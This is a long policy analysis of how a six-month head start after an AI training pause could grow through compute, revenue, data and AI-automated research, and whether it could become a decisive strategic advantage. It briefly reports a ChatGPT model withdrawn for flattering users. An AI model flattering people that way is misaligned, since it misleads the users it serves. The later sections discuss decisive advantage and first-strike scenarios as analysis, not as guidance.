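Records from AI agents would give the early starter a clearer advantage. An agent carries out a task with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, and the record shows whether the fix worked. A stronger agent attempts longer tasks, so its successes and failures cover work that the waiting state's agents cannot yet do. These records are stored on the company's servers and don't leak easily. But the waiting state would start collecting similar records as soon as it released a comparable model.

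Developers also train models in purpose-built environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring, such as handling refunds in a simulated online shop. Engineers can build these during a pause unless its limits on research forbid it, and an outside supplier can sell the same environment to companies in both countries. A waiting state could therefore restart with more environments than it had before. An early restart would bring a clearer advantage in model-generated data, the worked solutions that a strong model writes to train the next one. The early starter's new model would write better solutions than any paused model could, and a waiting state could get them only by distillation or theft.

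All this would matter more if anyone had shown that usage data makes frontier models much better. JPMorganChase asserts that every deployment of a cheap Chinese model produces data and feedback that improve the next one, but it offers no measurements. An early experiment supports the idea. In 2022 OpenAI retrained versions of GPT-3 on prompts that came largely from customers, and people preferred a small retrained version's answers to those of the original model, which was over a hundred times larger. But customers supplied only prompts, while hired labellers wrote and ranked the answers used in training. Users' judgements can also do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a ChatGPT model, among other changes, and withdrew the model within days because it flattered people too much.

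Comparisons between companies don't suggest a large effect either. OpenAI serves around a billion people, yet Anthropic's best model was harder to beat than OpenAI's in Moonshot's published benchmark results for Kimi K3. Open Chinese models have kept improving even though many companies run them on their own machines, where the developers can't see the usage. Neither comparison is conclusive. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, and a smaller amount of data about difficult work could be more useful than a larger amount from casual conversations.

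### The companies' income

Newspapers usually report AI revenue as a run rate, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. The asset manager Evli cites a Bloomberg figure of $40 billion for OpenAI's run rate in August 2026. At the end of September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that the run rate was close to $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the Axios figure, and such a large jump in a few weeks may mean that the two figures measure different things.

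Anthropic's figures are firmer because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Its amended filing gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The third-quarter figure works out to about $68 billion a year, close to the $65 billion run rate that Bloomberg reported for July. Anthropic itself left the run-rate line of its first filing blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

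However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth has slowed. Based on the filed figures, revenue rose 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes this change to $5 billion spent on short-term computing capacity.

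### What six months of exclusive sales would buy

If the early starter's leading company had the only new generation of models on the market for six months, and those models earned as much as all of Anthropic's products did from April to September 2026, they would bring in $28.5 billion. That is a generous estimate of the gain from going first, since many customers would have paid for older models anyway.

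Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a capital cost of $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of capacity, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. The site is Chinese and uses Chinese chips, so an American one may cost more or less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, which is a lower $22 billion per gigawatt.

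| Money available for building | Capacity at $38bn per GW | Capacity at $22bn per GW |
|---|---|---|
| All the revenue: $28.5bn | 760 MW | 1,280 MW |
| A tenth of the revenue: $2.85bn | 76 MW | 128 MW |
| Anthropic's operating profit over those six months: $0.4bn | 11 MW | 18 MW |

At the higher price, the capacity in the top row would equal 40% of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But no company can spend all its revenue on new data centres, because it also has to pay its staff and run the models it sells. The middle row uses the adjusted profit margin that Anthropic claimed for the first half of 2026 (Tsai 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). The bottom row uses the ordinary profit margin, which was almost zero.

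The bottom row understates how much training Anthropic could fund, because that profit is what remained after it had paid for research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Part of this served customers and part went on developing new models. Revenue from exclusive sales would therefore mostly pay for running and improving models during the head start, leaving little to build capacity that outlasts it.

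An early restart could bring in much more money from investors than from customers. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue grows enormously or if investors and lenders keep believing that it will. Six months as the only seller of a new generation of models would strengthen that belief, and the resulting investment might pay for far more data centres than the sales themselves. It could also weaken confidence in the companies that had to wait. This effect is real but hard to quantify, and borrowing is already getting more expensive. According to The Brussels Times, bonds tied to AI pay about 1.15 percentage points more than safe government debt, compared with 0.78 for comparable companies in general.

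### Customers who buy on price

Companies in a state that waits to resume training would keep selling their existing models, and many customers don't need the best model. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. Fortune (2026) reports that American start-ups and even some Fortune 500 companies have quietly adopted Chinese models to save money.

The change is clearest on OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many models. Evli cites Bloomberg figures showing that the Chinese share of its traffic rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. By the autumn, The Brussels Times put the American share at around 30%, down from 70% a year earlier. American companies lost these customers even though their models led on most tests throughout this period.

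OpenRouter's users can switch models by changing a line of code, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most buyers, and they account for little of the spending on AI. Evli puts the annual revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu on the order of $1 billion, around 1% of what the American leaders earn. Epoch AI's figure is 10%, because it counts six companies and includes their indirect AI revenue from cloud services and advertising. On either estimate, Chinese developers have won a large share of the traffic at prices that bring in very little to spend on training.

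Large customers seem more loyal. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and more than half of those who spend over $100,000 a year use both its models and its applications, which makes leaving harder. An early starter could therefore expect to keep a good part of the business it won during its head start, mainly from companies that had rebuilt their work around its products. It would keep much less of the business from services like OpenRouter once a cheaper model of similar quality appeared.

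### How long each advantage would last

Computing power would give the most lasting advantage, but only if the waiting state built less capacity than it otherwise would have. If that state kept building, it would restart with the same share of the world's chips as before, and the early starter would have gained only the use of its own chips in the meantime.

The advantage in staff would be the next most durable, because researchers who emigrate and settle may stay for good, although few would probably move over a six-month wait. Revenue is less durable because customers can leave, but the early starter keeps whatever it has already turned into chips or long contracts. The advantage in data would probably fade first, within months of the waiting state's first new release. This last judgement is the least certain, because the companies that know what their usage data is worth have published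 little about it.

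## Whether AI-assisted research makes a head start grow

The new model itself may be the most useful thing a state gains by resuming training early, because AI now does much of the work of AI research. If a better model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner, is better still, and speeds up research again, in a loop called recursive acceleration. A state that waited would miss several rounds of this loop while it worked with its pre-pause models, so the gap could keep widening after both states were training again.

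### What a six-month delay means on different paths

Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them six months late. The delay stays constant, but the capability gap depends on how capability grows along that path. In every column below, capability starts at 100 and doubles in the first year. Steady progress adds the same amount each month, and exponential progress adds the same percentage. On the faster-than-exponential path, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Each pair lists the early starter's level first.

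| Months since the early starter resumed | Steady | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 and 100 | 141 and 100 | 133 and 100 |
| 12 | 200 and 150 | 200 and 141 | 200 and 133 |
| 18 | 250 and 200 | 283 and 200 | 400 and 200 |

With steady progress, the gap stays at 50 points but matters less over time. With exponential progress, the early starter is always 41% ahead. On the last path, the early starter begins 33% ahead and has twice the waiting state's capability by month 18 and three times by month 21.

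It isn't obvious which column describes AI today. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. On that scale progress looks steady, and a six-month head start would be worth about 7 points. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each point on the index as the same percentage gain in capability, so the same straight line represents exponential growth. Whether a gap is growing therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

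### Diminishing returns and scarce experiments

Cunningham and colleagues give a test for whether the loop can sustain itself. It measures how much faster researchers find new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and staff and chips stay constant. Algorithmic efficiency rises as the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls. If the rate of finding improvements rises by more than 1%, progress keeps accelerating without any new inputs. If it rises by exactly 1%, progress is exponential, and if it rises by less, progress gradually slows down.

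The test adds two effects together:

direct effect of efficiency on new discoveries + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

Diminishing returns reduce the direct effect because researchers find the easy improvements first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this term has been well below one. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can only become twice as fast. If the whole sum is below one, a waiting state with the same staff and chips would catch up in percentage terms without copying anything, because it would still have easier discoveries left to make.

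AI also helps with some parts of research much more than others. If writing code took half of all research time, writing it instantly would only double the speed of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this at Anthropic, where human review of AI-written code has become the constraint. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites Anthropic's figure that its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up where AI helps, then stalls until AI can also help with the part holding everything else back.

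The other limit on a growing head start is computing power for experiments. Testing a new idea means training a model with it, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A thousand AI systems doing research would soon have far more ideas than chips to test them on. The one attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips was inconclusive. Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a country with a fixed stock of chips would gain little from discovering them.

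*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older source, argues that limited computing power may slow AI research less than it seems to. It points to improvements made after a model's main training, many of which come from people finding new tricks to get more out of an existing system. These need few large experiments, so plentiful AI labour could speed them up even with no new chips.

The disagreement matters a lot to a state that is waiting to resume training. The state can buy chips while it waits, if the agreement allows, but it can't lawfully train better models. So the more that experiments limit progress, the less the state loses by waiting.

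### Two equal countries, six months apart

Gan's model makes it possible to put numbers on this. His capability index runs from 0, where AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. A country at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. What follows is arithmetic on Gan's illustrative inputs, for two countries with equal computing power and no diffusion between them. In month *t* a country at level *F* advances by

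monthly progress = 0.0123 × 10^*F* × 2^(*t*/12)

The recursive factor, 10^*F*, makes research at level 1 ten times as fast as at level 0 for the same computing power. The last factor accounts for chips. Computing power doubles every six months, but research speed rises only with its square root, so more computing power alone doubles research speed every twelve months. The starting speed, 0.0123, is set so that the whole path takes 18 months.

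Dividing both sides by 10^*F* and adding up the progress from month 0 to month *t* gives

1 − 10^(−*F*) = 0.492 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1)

At month 18, the bracket equals 1.828 and the right-hand side 0.9, so *F* is 1, as it should be. At month 6, when the waiting state restarts, the bracket equals 0.414 and the right-hand side 0.204, so the gap is *F* = −log₁₀(0.796), or about 0.10.

If the waiting state's computing power stood still while it waited, it repeats the early starter's path six months late. If its computing power kept growing, it restarts with twice as much as the early starter had on its first day, and the 1 in the bracket becomes 2^(6/12), or 1.414.

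| | Early starter | Waiting state, chips frozen | Waiting state, chips still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Month 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Month 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Reaches level 1 | month 18 | month 24 | month 20.4 |

In the last column, the early starter's head start in capability grows from 0.10 to 0.48, while its head start in time shrinks from six months to under three. The waiting state finishes only 2.4 months after the early starter.

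The recursive part of the equation doesn't affect those 2.4 months. In this model, reaching level 1 takes a fixed total amount of research capacity, so the waiting state has to make up what it missed in its first six months. It does this at the end, when it has more chips and can do more research each month. If AI gave no help to research but the path still took 18 months, the gap would stay at 0.23 throughout and the waiting state would still finish 2.4 months late. AI-assisted research makes a given delay far more dangerous near the end of the path without making it longer.

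The result is more sensitive to how fast computing power grows. Gan assumes it quadruples every year, but Epoch AI's chip sales figures, used in the previous section, show growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the waiting state would finish 3.2 months late.

### A long pause makes six months worth more

The example starts the clock with the chips that each country had when the pause began. After a real pause both would have more. If computing power kept doubling every six months while the models stood still, each country would restart with a stockpile that let it run through Gan's path much faster. The same equation gives these results for a six-month head start, assuming that both countries kept building throughout:

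| Length of the pause before the early starter resumes | Early starter reaches level 1 after | Waiting state's level on that day | Waiting state finishes later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0.52 | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 0.29 | 3.4 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 0.04 | 4.3 months |

After a two-year pause, the early starter would be almost finished before its rival was allowed to begin. The numbers in the bottom row probably exaggerate, since a large training run takes months however many chips a company owns, and people need time to read the results of experiments. But the direction seems right. A head start that looks modest when governments sign an agreement could cover most of the remaining path by the time they lift it, unless the agreement also limits chips. (Whether anybody could turn a lead of a few months into something permanent is a separate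 question.)

All of this depends on better models speeding up research about as much as Gan assumes. He chose the tenfold factor rather than estimating it.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, where AI does large pieces under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

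Anthropic supplied both the evidence and the grading for the index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models rated how automated each one was. The index also measures who does the work, which is a poor guide to how fast results arrive. If Claude began doing a quarter of the tasks and people spent the time they saved checking its output, the index would rise but research would go no faster.

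OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern." By OpenAI's own measurements, the system can work under human direction to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher and less reliable. In April, Anthropic's researchers put the gain from its Mythos Preview model at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* warns that such estimates have to allow for low-value work that people would never have done without AI. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad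 at judging their own productivity gains from AI. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate a lot well before AI automates all of it.

### Whether progress has sped up

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that, by August, Anthropic's own index put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic itself had reported no sustained twofold acceleration as of September.

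The best evidence so far appeared on 5 November, after METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to training and computing data, scores of unreleased models, and staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the pace on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR's broader range, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power didn't explain it.

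That is much less than some employees reported in informal Slack polls, where they said the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the company, report that Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If eight times the code came with roughly twice the progress, either most of the extra code doesn't advance the frontier or the rest of the research process can't keep up with it.

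METR lists reasons why even 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also relied on Anthropic for nearly all its data, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful to readers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. If he's right, the methods behind recursive acceleration can leak to a state that waits.

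One company's acceleration is also different from a country's. Todd considered rival explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* after the first Mythos results. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have been catching up, or it might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. METR's findings count against the compute explanation. Anthropic may still have been catching up, which would reconcile METR's result with Epoch AI's, since a company can speed up for a year while the best American score rises at its old rate.

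### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their test into a product:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × points gained from better methods > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds on Epoch AI's index. The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

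One estimate of how close AI-assisted research is to making a head start grow compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower when it came out in February 2025 and gave engineers no clear benefit. Even if the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported is accurate, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. It would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold at which a head start grows.

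That result is uncertain. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress that the economists collect is tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, which the fourfold figure would pass. However, a twofold productivity gain, at the top of the range METR found when it surveyed technical workers, comes to only 4% a point and fails both versions of the test. It seems that AI-assisted research probably does not make a head start grow yet. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the authors think the return has been rising.

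They expect any acceleration to appear first in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. A head start could then grow in software and perhaps hacking, while the gap between the two countries stayed about the same in everything else.

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. Fist and colleagues think that full automation might only keep the present trend going, if improvements keep getting harder to find. On 28 September, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the subject. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper describes some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. In August 2025, experts had given a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power (chips multiplied by algorithmic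 efficiency) would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters had given 8%. By the time a pause agreed now ended, the loop could easily be much stronger than anything METR measured.

### What to measure at the restart

Whether a head start grows or fades depends on how fast better models raise the early starter's research speed and how fast diffusion closes the gap, both measured in percent per month. Gan's equations imply that a small gap between two otherwise equal countries grows if the first rate is larger. At his diffusion rate of 10.6% a month, AI would have to double research speed in less than about six and a half months for the gap to grow.

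On METR's figures, AI-assisted research is not close to making a head start grow. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast in a year, or a little over 4% faster each month. METR's upper figure, a 3-fold speed-up, gives about 7%. Both are below Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6% a month, so a six-month head start would fade. If the early starter kept its models closed and halved diffusion to 5.3%, the head start would grow on the upper figure and fade slowly on the central one. In the worked example's 18-month path, the monthly gain from AI passes 10.6% after about a year, so an early lead would fade at first and then widen. These comparisons are rough because Gan fitted his diffusion rate to a weak follower and METR studied a single company.

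The most valuable measurement would be how much the early starter's new model speeds up research compared with the best pre-pause model, which the waiting state can still use. Comparing the new model with no AI at all would overstate the advantage. A trial could assign one of the two models to each of several similar teams and give them all the same number of chips and the same research problems. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was rising.

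The inspectors would also need to know how much chips limit research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a low-cost survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. Outsiders don't know the agents' share, though OpenAI says that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. The inspectors would need to measure diffusion separately, for example by counting the months until the waiting state can reproduce each of the early starter's results.

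Companies could do some of this before anyone resumed training, by comparing two existing models. But nobody can know the effect of the first new model until someone has trained it, and by then part of the head start is over. The early starter would also own most of the data and would have the same reason to withhold it from a rival that Anthropic had to withhold it from the public.

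## When a temporary lead becomes lasting power

A waiting state could accept being behind for a year or two if it knew it would catch up. Its greater fear is that the early starter would use its lead to end the competition for good. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for a project to "achieve complete world domination" a "decisive strategic advantage".

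Americans who favour racing ahead use milder phrases, such as Dario Amodei's "robust military superiority". Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats these as equivalent to Bostrom's term. But a lead far short of world domination could still be decisive for the state that waited if the early starter could use it to impose lasting terms, such as forcing its rival to give up frontier training permanently.

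### Three tests of a decisive lead

A lead could count as decisive when a state passes its rival's best model, when it reaches some final capability first, or when it has held a usable capability alone for long enough to do something its rival can't undo. The same lead can be decisive by one of these tests and not by another.

They do so in Gan's example of a follower that trains alone throughout a 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after 12 months, so it wins by the first test. But the leader overtakes it again about two months after restarting and reaches the final capability first, at month 39.6, so the follower loses by the second test.

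The third test depends on what the follower could do with a somewhat better model during its lead of about 26 months. In his analysis of secret training, Gan assumes that being overtaken is itself a serious loss. He acknowledges that this makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable before anyone reaches the final capability.

The length of the lead required also matters. Gan considers two equally capable countries and supposes that a secret programme becomes decisive after a certain amount of progress. If six months' progress at full speed is enough, neither country would pay for the monitoring needed to maintain a pause. If it takes twelve months' progress, the pause can last about a year, and if it takes eighteen, almost two years.

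The third test is the most useful for judging a staggered restart, because the other two don't cover what the winner would do with its lead.

### Whether such a capability exists

The argument that an early restart brings lasting power has four premises:

1. AI can provide a capability strong enough to impose terms on a major power.
2. The early starter can deploy it within the head start.
3. Rivals can't copy it or deter its use in that time.
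4. The holder uses it.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument a 41% chance. If they gave each premise a 50% chance instead, the whole argument would have about a 6% chance.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. That advantage could come from faster research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace, which seems unlikely to be enough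 to overwhelm a major power. At a hundred times the speed, it would amount to fifty years.

Mateusz doubts that even a very large advantage would be enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed to get the governments it wanted. But an early starter wouldn't have to govern its rival, which weakens the comparison. It might only have to disable a few dozen large data centres and keep them disabled. China, however, has nuclear weapons, which none of those opponents had.

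In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's claim, one participant cited the conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards as a case on the other side. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish, so superior weapons don't explain the conquests by themselves.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In a staggered restart, the waiting state would know when its rival was due to resume training and could prepare, although the results of that training might still surprise it.

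### Deploying it within the head start

A trained model has no military effect until someone uses it. Graylin, a technology executive and Asia Society fellow, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that approving a model for secret American military networks can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that American forces planned their recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays.

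So the lead that matters is the lead in fielded systems:

lead in the field = lead in training + rival's deployment time − own deployment time

Suppose the United States trains a model six months before China but takes twelve months to deploy it, while China takes four. China would then deploy its model two months earlier. Only the twelve-month figure has any supporting evidence, and a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would surely skip some procedures. But it would then rely on an untested system in the most dangerous confrontation it could choose. Graylin thinks the American advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless Washington were willing to use the system in an all-out first strike.

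Hardware would take even longer. If the decisive capability were a new missile defence or a fleet of drones, the early starter would have to design it, build factories, produce it in quantity and train people to use it. AI might shorten all of these steps, but very few weapons programmes could be completed before an equal rival caught up. In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, a six-month head start brought the early starter to the final level only about two to four months before such a rival.

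Computer attacks are the main exception. An attacker can use a new hacking model on the day that training ends.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. It remained the only state with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. This monopoly lasted 49 months, far longer than any head start discussed so far.

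The first two premises were true, since the atomic bomb worked and the United States had used it. The Soviet Union took four years to build its own. During that time, Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and Washington never attacked to stop him or his bomb program.

It remains unclear whether the US nuclear monopoly could have been decisive. In the discussion that KatjaGrace led, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the few bombs it had. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and still recovered. He expected an attack to provoke Stalin into taking the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either view. A third participant, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, thought the United States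 would probably have declined an even chance of world hegemony or destruction.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that support both sides of the argument. The first bombs were scarce and did nothing to help design better ones, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model and use them to build its successor. That would make a lead in AI more dangerous. But AI methods spread much more easily than enriched uranium, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945. An early starter that wanted to dictate terms would have to find and disable almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or convince its rival that it could.

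The monopoly is most useful as evidence about the fourth premise. A government held an enormous advantage for four years, knew it was temporary, and still didn't use it to secure a permanent one, though a different government might. Mateusz notes that people who call for racing ahead rarely explain how the United States would turn a lead into lasting influence. Amodei, an exception, suggests that a coalition of democracies offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Such an offer would take years to work, so the coalition would have to stay ahead for much longer than six months.

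### Mythos Preview and the cyber lead

Claude Mythos Preview showed how quickly a lead in hacking can alarm governments and shrink. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its capabilities. The Los Angeles Times reported on 11 May that people in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, capable of breaking into government databases, banks and health systems.

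In response, American officials quietly discussed reviving negotiations on an emergency channel for AI before President Trump's visit to Beijing that week. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that the Trump administration had previously shown little interest in such talks but that this had changed within weeks. Some Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", according to Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, however, found almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

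Anthropic's lead over its nearest American competitor seems to have lasted weeks. Graylin cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at cyber tasks, and reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. The American lead over China in hacking was longer, at several months by the estimates given earlier.

Measured against the four premises, Mythos had a powerful capability that was ready to use at once, but its developer couldn't keep it exclusive for long, and no government is known to have used it to impose terms on a rival. The lack of known use is limited evidence, since intelligence agencies don't announce which tools they use. The case is also limited because Mythos was one model from one company, released while other developers were still training models. During a head start, developers in the waiting state couldn't have responded with a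 new model, as happened with GPT-5.5.

### Whether an economic lead compounds

An early starter might gain lasting power without threatening anybody if its economy outgrew its rival's by enough. Sytsma (2026) models this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the American research organisation RAND. His shorter article of the same title starts from the historical pattern that would have to break. Britain once dominated machinery and the United States semiconductors, but both leads eroded as rivals imitated them and further gains got harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't make America dominant, and which every developed country now has. That comparison is useful only if AI turns out to be the same kind of technology.

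Sytsma describes three ways a lead could compound instead. Better AI can speed up AI research, as discussed in the previous section. Wide use can produce data that improve the technology, which leads to wider use. Income from AI can buy chips, which allow more use and better models.

His simplest case, in which chips are plentiful, follows two gaps between the leader and the follower, one in the quality of their technology and one in how widely they use it:

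yearly change in technology gap = β × gap in use − *c* × technology gap

yearly change in gap in use = ρ × technology gap − *d* × gap in use

Here *c* and *d* are the rates at which the follower closes each gap, β (beta) measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ (rho) measures how much better technology spreads its use. If *c* and *d* are positive, the gaps grow when

βρ > *cd*

If the follower closes both gaps at 20% a year, *cd* is 0.04, and the gaps grow when β and ρ are both above 0.2. If AI improves itself fast enough to make *c* negative, the gaps grow whatever the other values are.

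Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, adding chips and investment to the model. He counts an advantage as extreme if the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. To get there from equality, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster throughout. These are his results for economies where investment responds quickly:

| Length of head start | Gap fades | Gap grows, but stays under a hundredfold | Gap reaches a hundredfold |
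|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes the chance that the gap fades. This is because, in the model, the rates determine whether a gap grows, and the head start sets only its initial size. The runs in the middle column are also much milder than they sound, since the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

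The last column reflects Sytsma's choice of parameter ranges and is not a forecast. He draws the self-improvement rate from −0.30 to 0.50, so in five of every eight simulations the technology gap reinforces itself from the start. The ranges for β and ρ also favour growing gaps, even without self-improvement. He acknowledges that these two parameters have no empirical basis and draws both from 0 to 1. With the 20% closing rates above, 83% of such draws satisfy βρ > *cd*.

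The results depend heavily on the rate of diffusion, which nobody has measured well. Sytsma's follower closes the technology gap at no more than 30% a year, so the gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve. At Gan's rate, an extra gap halves in about six and a half months. Using that rate in the same inequality, with the gap in use still closing at 20% a year, reduces the share of gaps that grow from 83% to 40%. The comparison is imperfect because Gan measures the best models, while Sytsma measures technology across an economy, which spreads more slowly.

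In the model, a gap that reaches a hundredfold typically takes about 10 years to do so if AI improves itself and 14.5 years if it doesn't, although a few runs took only three. Sytsma also lets the follower slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of hardware once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong response prevents the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement and 12% of those with it. But the follower would have to be able to carry out such a policy. It looks a lot like what the United States already does to China, and China doesn't control the supply of advanced AI chips.

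The model also covers only income, leaving out alliances, third countries and military power. It assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and work reliably.

### The case that there is no finish line

Graylin mainly objects to the idea of a finish line. He thinks AI will keep improving in many directions, that there will be no single point at which one country becomes all-powerful, and that competitors will copy each advance. He estimates the American lead at two to three months, which is lower than the wider evidence supports. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues against a related objection, that other projects will always be only slightly behind the leader and will form coalitions against it.

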